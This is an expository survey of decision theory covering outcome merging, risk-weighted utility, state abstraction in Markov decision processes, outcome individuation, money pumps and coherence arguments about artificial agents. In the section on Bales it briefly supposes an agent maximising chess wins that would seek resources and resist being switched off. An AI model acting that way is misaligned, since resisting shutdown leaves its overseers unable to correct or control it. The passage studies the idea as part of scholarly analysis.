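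She can also put limits on an average she can't estimate, since it must lie between the best and worst of the outcomes she has merged. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is worth something between 0 and 8, so carrying it scores between 5.6 and 8 overall. Leaving it behind scores 7, which is inside that range, so she has to find out about the wind. If leaving it had scored 5, nothing she could learn about the wind would have changed her decision, and she could have left the rainy days merged.

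This assumes that the probabilities of the merged states are correct. In a table whose values run from 0 to 10, moving a probability of 0.1 from one state to another can change an act's score by as much as 1 point, which equals carrying's lead in the original table.

### Risk-weighted utility and the Allais gambles

Partition invariance depends on the theory's way of averaging, and a theory that averages differently may lose it. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a person to care more about how things go in the worse cases than expected utility theory does. List a gamble's utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. The gamble's value is

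REU = u₁ + Σ r(probability of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The person starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, improvements count for less and the person is averse to risk. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². Since p² is the chance that two independent tries both reach a given level, a gamble's value is then what someone would get on average if she played it twice and kept the worse result.

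Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show in *Risk writ large* that merging outcomes can change a gamble's value under such a theory. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has a risk-weighted value of (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. The two lower outcomes by themselves form an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth (1/2)² = 1/4. Merging them produces a gamble that gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9. Ordinary expected utility theory values the gamble at 1 with or without merging.

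Entering 3/8 instead of 1/4 in the merged cell brings the value of this gamble back to 5/9. If the third outcome were −1 instead of 2, the merged pair would be the better part of the gamble, and the entry that keeps the value unchanged would be 1/4. The right entry for the pair depends on the gamble's other outcomes, so a person can't work it out once and use it everywhere, as the commuter can with her 4.

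Buchak accepts this and says that her theory applies to final outcomes, which settle everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg object that her best-known argument for the theory uses a small world. The argument concerns a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The last two columns of the table give risk-weighted values, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

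| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | Value if prizes are final | Value with background luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 90% | – | 10% | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 89% | 11% | – | 0.012 | −0.079 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory does not allow both. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of a million, and C and D share an 89 per cent chance of nothing. In each pair the remaining 11 per cent is either a million for certain or a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million, so whoever prefers the million in the first choice should prefer it in the second. The theory can allow both preferences if ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million counts as a separate outcome. Risk-weighted utility gives both without redescribing the outcomes, as the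 fifth column shows.

But a million dollars, like Jones's convertible, is a gamble, because its value depends on the winner's luck in the rest of her life. Thoma and Weisberg represent this luck by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the last column, B now ranks above A and C still ranks above D, just as they would for someone who maximises ordinary expected utility with the same numbers.

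We can see why by thinking of p² as two tries, of which only the worse counts. With A, both tries bring a million, so the worse try is always the one with the worse luck, which lowers A's value by 0.113 on average. With B, the two tries bring different prizes about 20 per cent of the time. The worse try is then nearly always the one with the smaller prize, and its luck is no worse than average. Luck therefore lowers B's value by only about 0.09, and the difference is larger than A's original lead of 0.01.

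The result depends on the numbers, and Thoma and Weisberg tried many others. They kept the standard deviation at 0.2 and varied the exponent in r(p) = pˣ from 1 to 10. No value gave both popular preferences, because D overtakes C before A overtakes B. A larger standard deviation only increases B's advantage. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but the range narrows as the standard deviation grows, and at 0.19 only values somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6 work. They think 0.1 is far too small, because it would mean being certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck will not outweigh the value of a million dollars. The exponents are also high, since someone with r(p) = p² would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. They also tried making luck matter less as the prize grows, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the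 three prizes, and B still beat A, but only by 0.945 to 0.944.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, objects to the bell curves. A million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so she gives it a lopsided curve, with most outcomes near the top and a long tail of bad ones, and gives winning nothing the opposite shape. She also lowers the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3. With these changes, her model again yields both popular preferences at what she presents as a spread of 0.17. But 0.17 is the scale parameter of a lopsided curve, whose standard deviation is about 0.106, close to the 0.1 that she concedes is implausible. On her figures, the chance that life with the million turns out no better than one could expect without it is still only about one in three million.

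Her other reply is that people who consider the Allais gambles are right to take the prizes at face value, because that is how thought experiments work. Someone who answers a question about a runaway trolley by offering to jump in front of it has not accepted the terms of the question. On this view, the simple version of the gambles is already the grand world for an imaginary case in which nothing else is uncertain. This seems a fair defence of the intuition, but it gives little help to someone making an actual choice, whose prizes are never final. It also doesn't explain why they should trust an intuition about a case so unlike any they will meet.

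The philosopher Edward McClennen offers a more general solution, which Thoma and Weisberg quote and reject. He says that evaluation has to stop somewhere, and that wherever the agent stops, she may treat the outcomes as black boxes whose contents don't matter. People do usually consider a gamble separately from the rest of their lives. But Thoma and Weisberg answer that the theory's advice would then depend heavily on how someone framed the problem. When another choice makes them relevant, the same person will care about the interest on her million, or about an illness that stops her enjoying it. It is odd to say that her ultimate values have changed between the two choices.

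Thoma and Weisberg add that even a convinced follower of Buchak has reason to use ordinary expected utility in small worlds. Buchak notes that, on plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend much the same choices in the grand world. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer in a small world as in the grand one, provided the averages are right, so its small-world answer comes close to what risk-weighted utility would recommend in the grand world. The Allais gambles show that applying risk-weighted utility directly to the small world may not give that recommendation. Thoma and Weisberg allow that a better model of background luck might still rescue risk-weighted utility, but until someone produces one, a person who wants to merge outcomes should average them in the ordinary way.

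### Merging states in a sequence of choices

So far the commuter has had two options and no chance to look out of the window. Suppose now that half of wet days and half of dry days are windy, and that she can see from the trees whether it is windy before she decides. On a calm day, carrying the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it scores 7, so she should take it. On a windy day, carrying scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and leaving still scores 7, so she should leave it. Following this plan, she averages 7.5. If calm and windy days are merged, carrying scores 6.8 and leaving scores 7. Both figures are correct, but a table without wind can't include the plan that scores 7.5. Partition invariance guarantees the scores of the acts that remain after the merger, but it doesn't guarantee that every act remains.

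This matters most when a person has to choose repeatedly, with new information each time. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an act. The state and act determine her reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an act to each state. Merging states here means treating several states as one, with the same act for all of them.

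In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan use a condition called bisimulation. Two states may share a class if every act has the same probability of leading from each of them to any given class. If each act also earns the same reward in both, we can treat them as one state without changing which acts are best. Their algorithm starts from any grouping of the states and finds the coarsest refinement that meets the condition. We can therefore start by grouping states with the same rewards, and the algorithm will split those groups only as far as the condition requires.

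For example, a lift takes a hotel porter to the second, third or fourth floor each morning, with equal probability. One guest on that floor has ordered breakfast. The guest's room is to the left on the second and third floors and to the right on the fourth. Delivering to the correct room is worth 10, and knocking on the wrong door is worth 0. Either way, the porter then goes back to the kitchen. The second and fourth floors have the same grey carpet, and the third has a red one.

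Someone choosing whether to turn left or right can treat the second and third floors as a single state, regardless of carpet, because on both floors turning left earns 10, turning right earns nothing, and either turn leads back to the kitchen. He shouldn't merge the second and fourth floors, even though both have grey carpet, because turning left earns 10 on the second and turning right earns 10 on the fourth. If he merged them, either turn would earn an average of 5, whereas he can earn 10 every time by reading the floor number first.

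The averages are also less stable than they were for the commuter. Suppose a staircase goes only to the second floor. When the porter takes it, a grey carpet always means the second floor, so turning left is worth 10 instead of 5. The correct average for a merged state therefore depends on how he got there, and so on the rest of his policy. Averages he learned in the lift will be wrong when he starts using the stairs.

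Bisimulation is a strict test, and weaker ones are sometimes enough. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put five in order, each of which merges at least as many states as the one before:

1. The states have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each class.
2. Every act has the same long-run value in each of them, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.
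3. Every act has the same long-run value in each of them if she acts optimally afterwards.
4. The states have the same best act, with the same value.
5. The states have the same best act.

The best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original one under any of the first four tests, but not always under the fifth. Suppose the porter can choose his floor, and the guest on the third floor tips 10 while the guest on the second tips 2. Turning left is best on both floors, so the fifth test lets him merge them. He then has no reason to prefer one floor to the other, and he may keep choosing the second and earning the smaller tip.

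The weaker tests, such as whether two states have the same value under optimal behaviour, generally require working out the optimal behaviour first, and after that there is no need to simplify the problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) raises this objection to exact abstractions and adds that in many environments no two states are exactly alike. As one remedy, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* considers finding an abstraction in one problem and reusing it in related ones. The 2017 paper instead relaxes the tests, so that states need only be similar.

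Suppose we merge states only if the long-run value of each act, with optimal behaviour afterwards, differs between them by at most ε. Abel and colleagues prove that the best policy for the merged problem then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in the original problem, whichever state the agent starts from. Their proof follows the same path as the 2e rule and adds a future to it. They first show that the value of any act in the merged problem is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true value. The act that looks best can therefore fall short of the act that is best by up to twice as much, 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

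The guarantee weakens quickly as future rewards count for more. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The loss is then at most 200ε, which is 1 when ε is 0.005. When ε is 0.05, the bound rises to 10 and guarantees nothing, because no policy could lose more than that anyway. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing even when ε is 0.005.

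The commuter could compare rainy days without solving her whole problem by using another version of the result, which merges states whose rewards and chances of moving to other states are within ε of each other. She can check this similarity directly, but it guarantees less. The bound is now 2ε × [1 + γ(N − 1)] / (1 − γ)³, where N is the number of states. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. This bound describes the worst case. In the simulated tasks that Abel and colleagues tried, merging similar states made the problems smaller with limited loss of value.

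Besides simplifying a decision, merging states can make value estimates more accurate when the values have to be learned from experience. Suppose an act is truly worth 5.2 in one state and 4.8 in another, and single trials vary around these values with a standard deviation of 3. If the agent has tried the act four times in each state, each separate estimate has a typical error of 1.5. If she merges the states and averages all eight trials, her estimate is biased by 0.2 for each state, but its typical error, including the bias, is about 1.1. A method by Jiang, which Abel and colleagues describe, uses statistical tests to choose between two abstractions on this basis. With more experience, the finer abstraction becomes the more accurate one.

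A more radical simplification drops the requirement that a model predict the next state correctly. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues proposed value equivalence as a standard for the models that artificial agents use to plan. A model meets this standard if it gives the correct sum of the reward and the expected value of the next state, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states. Suppose the hotel's back stairs lead with equal chances to the kitchen, worth 8, or the laundry, worth 2. A model in which they always lead to the lobby, worth 5, gives the right value for taking the stairs, though it is wrong about where they go. The model is adequate for a porter with those values, but if the laundry becomes worth 6, the stairs are worth 7 and the model still gives 5.

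### Simplified games

In the commuter's problem, more detail can never hurt as long as all the averages are right, because she can ignore it. But more detail can hurt when there is an opponent. In 2009, Waugh and colleagues showed that solving a finer abstraction of a game can produce a worse strategy than solving a coarser one.

For example, Ann and Bob play a card game in which each puts one coin in the pot. Ann draws one of three cards, of which one wins and two lose. She can check, in which case the card decides who takes the pot, or raise by another coin. If she raises, Bob can fold and lose his first coin, or match her coin and let the card decide. Unknown to Ann, Bob can see her card in a mirror behind her.

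In her first model of the game, neither player can tell the cards apart, so she has to do the same thing with every card. If she always raises and Bob always matches her, she loses twice as much as she would by checking, so she checks. Over 18 typical deals she wins 6 coins and loses 12, a net loss of 6. The mirror doesn't matter, because Bob never has a decision to make.

Then she refines the model so that she can tell her own cards apart but Bob still cannot. Her best strategy in this model is to raise with the winning card and to bluff with a losing card one time in six. Over 18 deals, that is 6 honest raises and 2 bluffs. Against this mixture, a Bob who cannot see her card does equally badly whether he folds or matches, and she expects to lose only 2 coins. But the real Bob folds against all 6 honest raises and matches both bluffs. She wins 6 coins on the honest raises, loses 4 on the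 bluffs and loses 10 on the deals where she checks. Her net loss is 8 coins, worse than with the cruder model.

The second model is more accurate, since Ann really can see her own card. She does worse with it because it gives her new ways to exploit an opponent who exists only in the model. If she had added the mirror to the model first, the extra detail about her own cards would not have hurt her. She would have seen that bluffing never works and lost 6 coins as before. In general, as long as the model includes everything the opponent can really see and do, modeling a player's own position in more detail only gives her more strategies, so the best result she can guarantee cannot get worse.

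## What counts as the same outcome

Merging treats two different outcomes as one, so it requires a way to tell that they were different. A table can't provide one, because two of its cells contain the same outcome only if whoever drew it up gave them the same label. The rule for deciding when two outcomes count as the same is called outcome individuation. The axioms of decision theory compare choices a person makes on different occasions, so whether she obeys them can depend entirely on this rule.

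### The last apple

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest choosing from a fruit basket. She takes an apple if there are two, but takes nothing if only one remains, because taking the last one would be rude. If an observer labels her options "apple" and "nothing", no utility function fits both choices, since it would have to rank "apple" both above and below "nothing". Her choices also violate contraction consistency, a standard condition that requires, ties aside, that someone who picks an option from a large menu also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

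If taking the last apple counts as a separate outcome, the conflict disappears. Suppose taking an ordinary apple is worth 8 to her, taking nothing is worth 5 and taking the last apple is worth 2. She then chooses the best option both times.

Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He does not think that relabeling the options would save the consistency condition. If an apple is described as a different option whenever the menu changes, the same option never appears on two menus, so a condition that compares choices across menus can't be applied to it.

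Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the single label "apple" and treat the guest's manners as a constraint. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option she may not take from it. Here the only pair is the one-apple basket and the apple. They then require her choice to be at least as good as every option the norm permits. The guest can always prefer an apple to taking nothing and still leave the last one, because taking nothing is then the only option the norm permits.

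Treating the last apple as forbidden suits a guest who would never take it, however hungry she was. A guest who would take it after two days without food is weighing manners against hunger, and treating "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome with its own utility describes her better. In both cases the observer has to know the norm first. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on the list of forbidden pairs, so an observer who wrote the list to fit a guest's choices could forbid everything she declined and call any behaviour rational.

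Sen's other example looks similar but needs no special rule. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers him tea or cocaine. As Bossert and Suzumura explain, he learns something about the household from the longer menu. Like Jones's convertible, "tea" is a gamble, and the offer of cocaine changes its probabilities. Suppose that tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to him, staying at home is worth 5, and tea in a house where people take cocaine is worth 0. If he initially thinks there is a 0.1 probability that people take cocaine in the house, accepting is worth 9. The offer raises that probability to 1, so accepting is then worth 0.

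### Fair tosses and regret

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related problem in 1967. In a common version of his example, a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Carla and Dev, who need it equally. She thinks it would be equally good for either of them to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. If each outcome is worth 10, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving the kidney directly to either patient. Expected utility theory therefore rules out her preference, though many people would share it.

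The doctor can include fairness in the outcomes. If the doctor assigns 12 to either patient getting the kidney by a fair toss, and 10 to either getting it outright, the toss is worth 12. The economist Mark Machina describes a similar case in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Her son loses, reminds her that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and demands another toss. The refined outcomes explain why she can refuse, since his sister has now won the treat fairly and a second toss could bring nothing better.

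Regret can also distinguish outcomes in the Allais gambles, where ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain million. But this redescription makes the choices consistent only if the regret is strong enough. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, "nothing, with regret" has to be worth less than −9, which is more than nine times as far below plain nothing as $1 million is above it. If $5 million is worth only 1.2, anything below −1 is enough. So some redescriptions are much easier to believe than others, even when all of them make the choices consistent.

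### The emptiness objection

Each of these refinements is reasonable by itself, but allowing them raises a problem for the whole theory.

1. The axioms apply to a person's preferences only once someone has settled which outcomes count as the same.
2. If outcomes are coarse, like "apple" or "Carla gets the kidney", reasonable people such as the guest and the doctor violate the axioms.
3. If anyone may refine outcomes without limit, no behaviour violates the axioms.
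4. Axioms that reasonable people violate are not requirements of rationality, and axioms that nobody can violate require nothing.

The theory is then either false or empty, unless some rule allows the guest and the doctor their distinctions and disallows others.

Someone could reject the second premise by calling the doctor irrational, since the toss saves no extra life. It is harder to call the guest irrational, because the guest is only being polite.

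The argument for the third premise starts by supposing that the description of every outcome includes the menu and the time. "An apple, from a basket of two, at 8.15" then never appears in any other choice. A chooser can violate conditions such as transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C) only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice, so nothing she does can violate them here. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever she takes on each occasion and 0 to whatever she leaves, and she will have maximised utility every time.

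### Two rules for telling outcomes apart

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to prefer an ordinary apple to the last one, so the guest can treat them as different outcomes. The doctor can also treat her outcomes as different if fairness is a good reason to prefer a toss. But it isn't rational to care, for its own sake, whether an apple arrives at 8.15 or 8.16. Those are the same outcome, and someone whose preferences reverse between the two minutes for no other reason violates the axioms.

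Broome's rule assumes that rationality sometimes requires people to be indifferent, which is the kind of assumption many decision theorists hoped to avoid. On a view that goes back to David Hume, people can be criticised as irrational for pursuing their aims badly or inconsistently, but not for having those aims. Followers of Hume think that a preference between any two different things can be rational. For them, Broome's rule counts any two different things as different outcomes, so the axioms again rule nothing out. Broome drew this conclusion himself and took it as an argument against Hume's view. The rule also makes consistency as controversial as ethics. Two observers may watch the doctor make the same choices and disagree about whether she is consistent, because one thinks that a fair toss matters and the other doesn't.

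In an essay from the same year, Philip Pettit instead appeals to what the agent cares about. People want things because of the properties they have, such as being sweet, cheap or polite to take. On his approach, two outcomes are the same if they share every property that matters to the agent, whether or not it should matter.

The two rules lead to different conclusions about a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who dislikes pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, but if both fell on Wednesday he would choose the ache. Under Broome's rule, the day cannot justify a preference, so agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday are the same outcome, and the man's preferences conflict. Under Pettit's rule, they are different outcomes because the day matters to him, so his preferences are consistent, though very odd.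 Someone who wants to predict what he will do should use Pettit's rule, because his choices depend on the day.

Pettit's rule is hard to apply because an observer must find out which properties an agent cares about. If he knows only her choices, he can always make them consistent by assuming that she cares about some further property, even the exact minute at which she gets an apple. He needs other evidence, such as her own explanation or some knowledge of how she decides. The guest can easily tell him about her manners, but if he has to ask her, he can no longer test whether she is consistent just by watching what she does.

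### Acts that fine outcomes rule out

Even a sensible refinement of the outcomes can cause mathematical problems. Savage requires a person to rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Broome calls this the "rectangular field assumption". If each state has an axis with all the outcomes marked along it, the acts fill the whole rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. With n outcomes and m states, there are nᵐ acts.

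The assumption is harmless for the doctor's coarse outcomes. With two states, heads and tails, and two outcomes, she has four acts. She can give the kidney to Carla regardless of the coin, give it to Dev regardless, give it to Carla on heads and Dev on tails, or do the reverse. If she distinguishes between a patient getting the kidney outright and getting it by a fair toss, there are four outcomes and 4² = 16 ways to assign them to the two states, but only four of these are possible. For example, one assignment gives Carla the kidney by a fair toss whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is impossible because a toss she wins either way isn't fair.

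Savage needs these acts to measure utilities. To find out how much a fair win adds, he would have the doctor compare acts that differ in only one state. One of them would have Carla win fairly on heads and Dev get the kidney outright on tails, but no such act exists. The doctor's preferences among the four possible acts are consistent, but they fit a utility of 12 for a fair win as well as they fit 10.1 or 50.

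The Bolker-Jeffrey theory does not need the rectangular field assumption. In Broome's account, the propositions that a person ranks need only be closed under "or" and "not", apart from the contradiction. Someone who can rank "Carla wins the toss" and "Dev wins the toss" must also be able to rank "Carla or Dev wins the toss", which describes something that can happen. We can also use the theory to test whether a person thinks two propositions equally likely, without inventing bets. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between Carla winning and Dev winning, but would think it worse if the kidney were lost in transit. Then she is indifferent between "Carla wins or the kidney is lost" and "Dev wins or the kidney is lost" only if she thinks the two patients equally likely to win.

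Jeffrey's averaging rule still restricts preferences when outcomes are described in fine detail. A doctor who prefers the toss to an outright gift must also prefer at least one of its results to an outright gift. She can't prefer the toss beforehand and then, once the coin has landed, consider neither result better than an outright gift. An observer who sees only her choices may be unable to check whether her preferences meet this restriction.

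### Money pumps

A more practical argument for consistency is that inconsistent people can lose money. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a trader who starts with an apple. She pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She now has an apple again, but has lost three pence. This is called a money pump, and philosophers use it to argue that preferences should be transitive.

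The trader has lost only if the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the beginning. Bales points out that the trader's utilities might depend on the time. The trader might prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences involve six different outcomes, each appearing only once, so they don't form a circle.

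People often pay to end up where they started. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace imagines an airline boasting to a traveller that it has money-pumped her. The traveller isn't worried, because the trip is what she paid for.

Under Broome's rule, we ask whether anything that changed between the trades could make it rational to want a carrot and then an apple. A month of eating carrots might, but the passing of a minute would not. Under Pettit's rule, we ask what the trader cares about. If she likes variety, she paid three pence for it. If she cares only about which fruit she ends up with and how much money she has, she was foolish to make the trades.

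### Utility over whole histories

The same dispute has come up in work on artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that highly capable artificial agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because others could exploit them if they didn't. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) collects statements of this idea, including one that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. Thornley denies that any theorem shows this.

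Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected in 2018 that all behaviour maximises some utility function. His argument uses functions defined over whole histories, meaning complete sequences of what an agent observes and does. For any rule for acting, such as a robot's rule of twitching in a particular pattern, one such function gives 1 to the act that the rule prescribes after each history so far and 0 to every other act. A robot that follows the rule gets the highest possible score at every step. So the prediction that a future machine will maximise expected utility doesn't exclude any behaviour, even twitching, unless it also says something about which utility function the machine will have. Such a function doesn't help predict what the fruit trader will do either, because an observer can fit one to her three swaps and then extend it so that she accepts a fourth or so that she refuses.

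Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agrees with Shah and compares two ways of defining an outcome. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, such as being in Berkeley, the traveller's preferences are circular. If outcomes are whole histories, he may just like round trips.

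Defining outcomes as momentary states of the world seems to give the axioms some content, but it excludes sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to settle whether she succeeded. The traveller also never returns to the same state, because he is older and remembers the trip. Ngo adds that an agent who is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. He later attached a note to his post saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by its general argument.

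Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions still constrain preferences. They cover hypothetical choices between all possible lotteries, including lotteries over whole histories, and a person who answered a long enough questionnaire about such lotteries could easily violate them. But a real agent lives through only one history, and an observer can always find a utility function that ranks that history first.

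One reply to Shah is that coherence has content once the domain is fixed to resources or simple goods. Suppose the fruit trader starts with 10 pence, and an outcome is just a fruit and a sum of money. If she judges each swap by what it leaves her with, her choices imply

(apple, 7p) > (carrot, 8p) > (banana, 9p) > (apple, 10p)

By transitivity, she prefers an apple and 7 pence to an apple and 10 pence. So no utility function on this domain that increases with money can fit her choices.

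The reply is correct, but the axioms don't require us to use that domain. Someone has to argue that the agent cares about fruit and money, not the order of its trades. For artificial agents, the argument usually depends on how people build them. A training process that scores an agent on its final results will tend to weed out agents that pay to go round in circles. Another suggestion is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes the agent is likely to distinguish between them. If nobody who trains, buys or selects robots cares which pattern a robot twitches in, all the patterns count as one outcome, which rules out Shah's function. This is similar to Broome's rule, but it depends on what developers and buyers care about instead of what it is rational to prefer. Evidence could show it to be wrong, because it is a claim about how agents are produced.

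### Whether artificial agents will avoid exploitation

Bales divides the argument about artificial agents into three claims and rejects all of them. The first is that a money pump supports each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. He finds no money pump for the third condition, which says that, given three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller figure. These choices may be unwise, but they don't guarantee a loss.

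The second claim is that capable agents won't be exploitable. Company boards are a counterexample of sorts. On a board of three directors, two may prefer plan X to Y, a different pair may prefer Y to Z, and the third pair may prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are then circular, but many successful companies have boards that vote this way. Bales suggests that exploitation through such preferences is either not much of a danger or worth accepting. Swindlers have easier methods, such as lying and making threats, which also work on people whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

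Becoming consistent can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an artificial agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop one of the three. If it drops the preference for C over A, the successor may prefer A to C and spend resources to get A instead of C, which the original agent considers worse. Bales still accepts a weaker version of the claim, that the threat of exploitation pushes agents some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet.

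The third claim is that if we knew an agent maximises expected utility, we would learn something useful about its behaviour. Bales rejects this because of the fruit trader, whose behaviour fits the theory once the time counts as part of each outcome. To make predictions, we have to restrict both the utility functions and the probabilities that an agent might have, since strange enough beliefs can explain any act, just as strange desires can. Bales suggests looking for such restrictions in current training methods, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions.

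Bales gives the example of a function that assigns 1 to each chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An agent with this function could probably win more games if it had more computers and nobody switched it off, so it would be likely to seek resources and try to survive. This prediction is important, but it depends on what the agent wants. An agent that valued only losing one game and then shutting down would also satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Bales therefore recommends using the theory as one model among several, and he thinks that in some cases it matters more to find out what goals artificial agents are likely to develop.

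## Experiments on choices over descriptions and hypothetical stakes

The dinner guest chose between real pieces of fruit, but much of the evidence about what people value comes from hypothetical choices, in which someone reads a line or two of text, names the option she would take and receives nothing. An analyst who builds a utility function from such answers assumes that she would choose the same way between the things the text describes. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption on people for decades. Researchers have more recently begun to fit utility functions to the answers of language models, and the assumption needs testing there too.

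### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) that rewording a choice can change which option most people choose. They asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

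As in McNeil's surgery experiment, the two versions describe the same events. An analyst could fit the answers by treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but it is hard to think of a reason to care about the difference. A better defence of the students is that "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some may have taken it to mean "at least 200". The surgery figures are harder to read this way, because each gives a number out of 100.

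In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, gave versions of the disease problem to more than 6,000 people. The effect went in the same direction as in the original experiment but was about half as large.

### Imaginary and real money

Even an accurately described choice may be a poor stand-in for a real one if the person choosing faces no consequences. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. At 40 per cent, the safer lottery is worth $1.76 on average and the riskier $1.60. At 50 per cent, the averages are $1.80 and about $1.98. Someone who cares only about averages therefore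 switches to the riskier lottery at 50 per cent, and someone who dislikes risk switches later.

Most people switched late even for these small sums. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were cash, but their answers hardly changed when the prizes were imaginary. So asking about an imaginary $77 would have shown roughly how people choose when the prize is a real $3.85.

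Glenn Harrison and other economists objected that most participants had gone through the menu at low stakes first, then with large imaginary prizes and finally with large real ones, so their earlier answers might have affected the later ones. Holt and Laury accepted the point and ran a new experiment without this sequence, reported in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005). Larger prizes again made people more cautious, but only when the prizes were real.

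Hypothetical bias also affects the prices people put on goods. Economists often ask people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as protecting a forest. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* pooled 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two on average. Outliers are common in this literature and can raise the average. If five studies found ratios of stated to actual payment of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5, the average would be 2, although four of the five found a much smaller bias.

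Overstated answers can still be consistent with one another. Suppose a woman says she would pay 40 euros to protect a forest and 20 to clean a river, but would really pay 20 and 10. Her answers rank the two projects correctly, and comparing the answers with each other would not reveal the overstatement. They mislead only when someone compares them with a real cost, for example by expecting her to pay 30 euros for the forest.

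### One gamble at a time

People may also give accurate answers about each choice separately and still choose badly overall. Narrow bracketing means evaluating each gamble as if it were the only one. Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration asks people to make two decisions together:

- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

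Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid a loss, so they choose A and D. Adding up the results shows what this pair of choices costs them.

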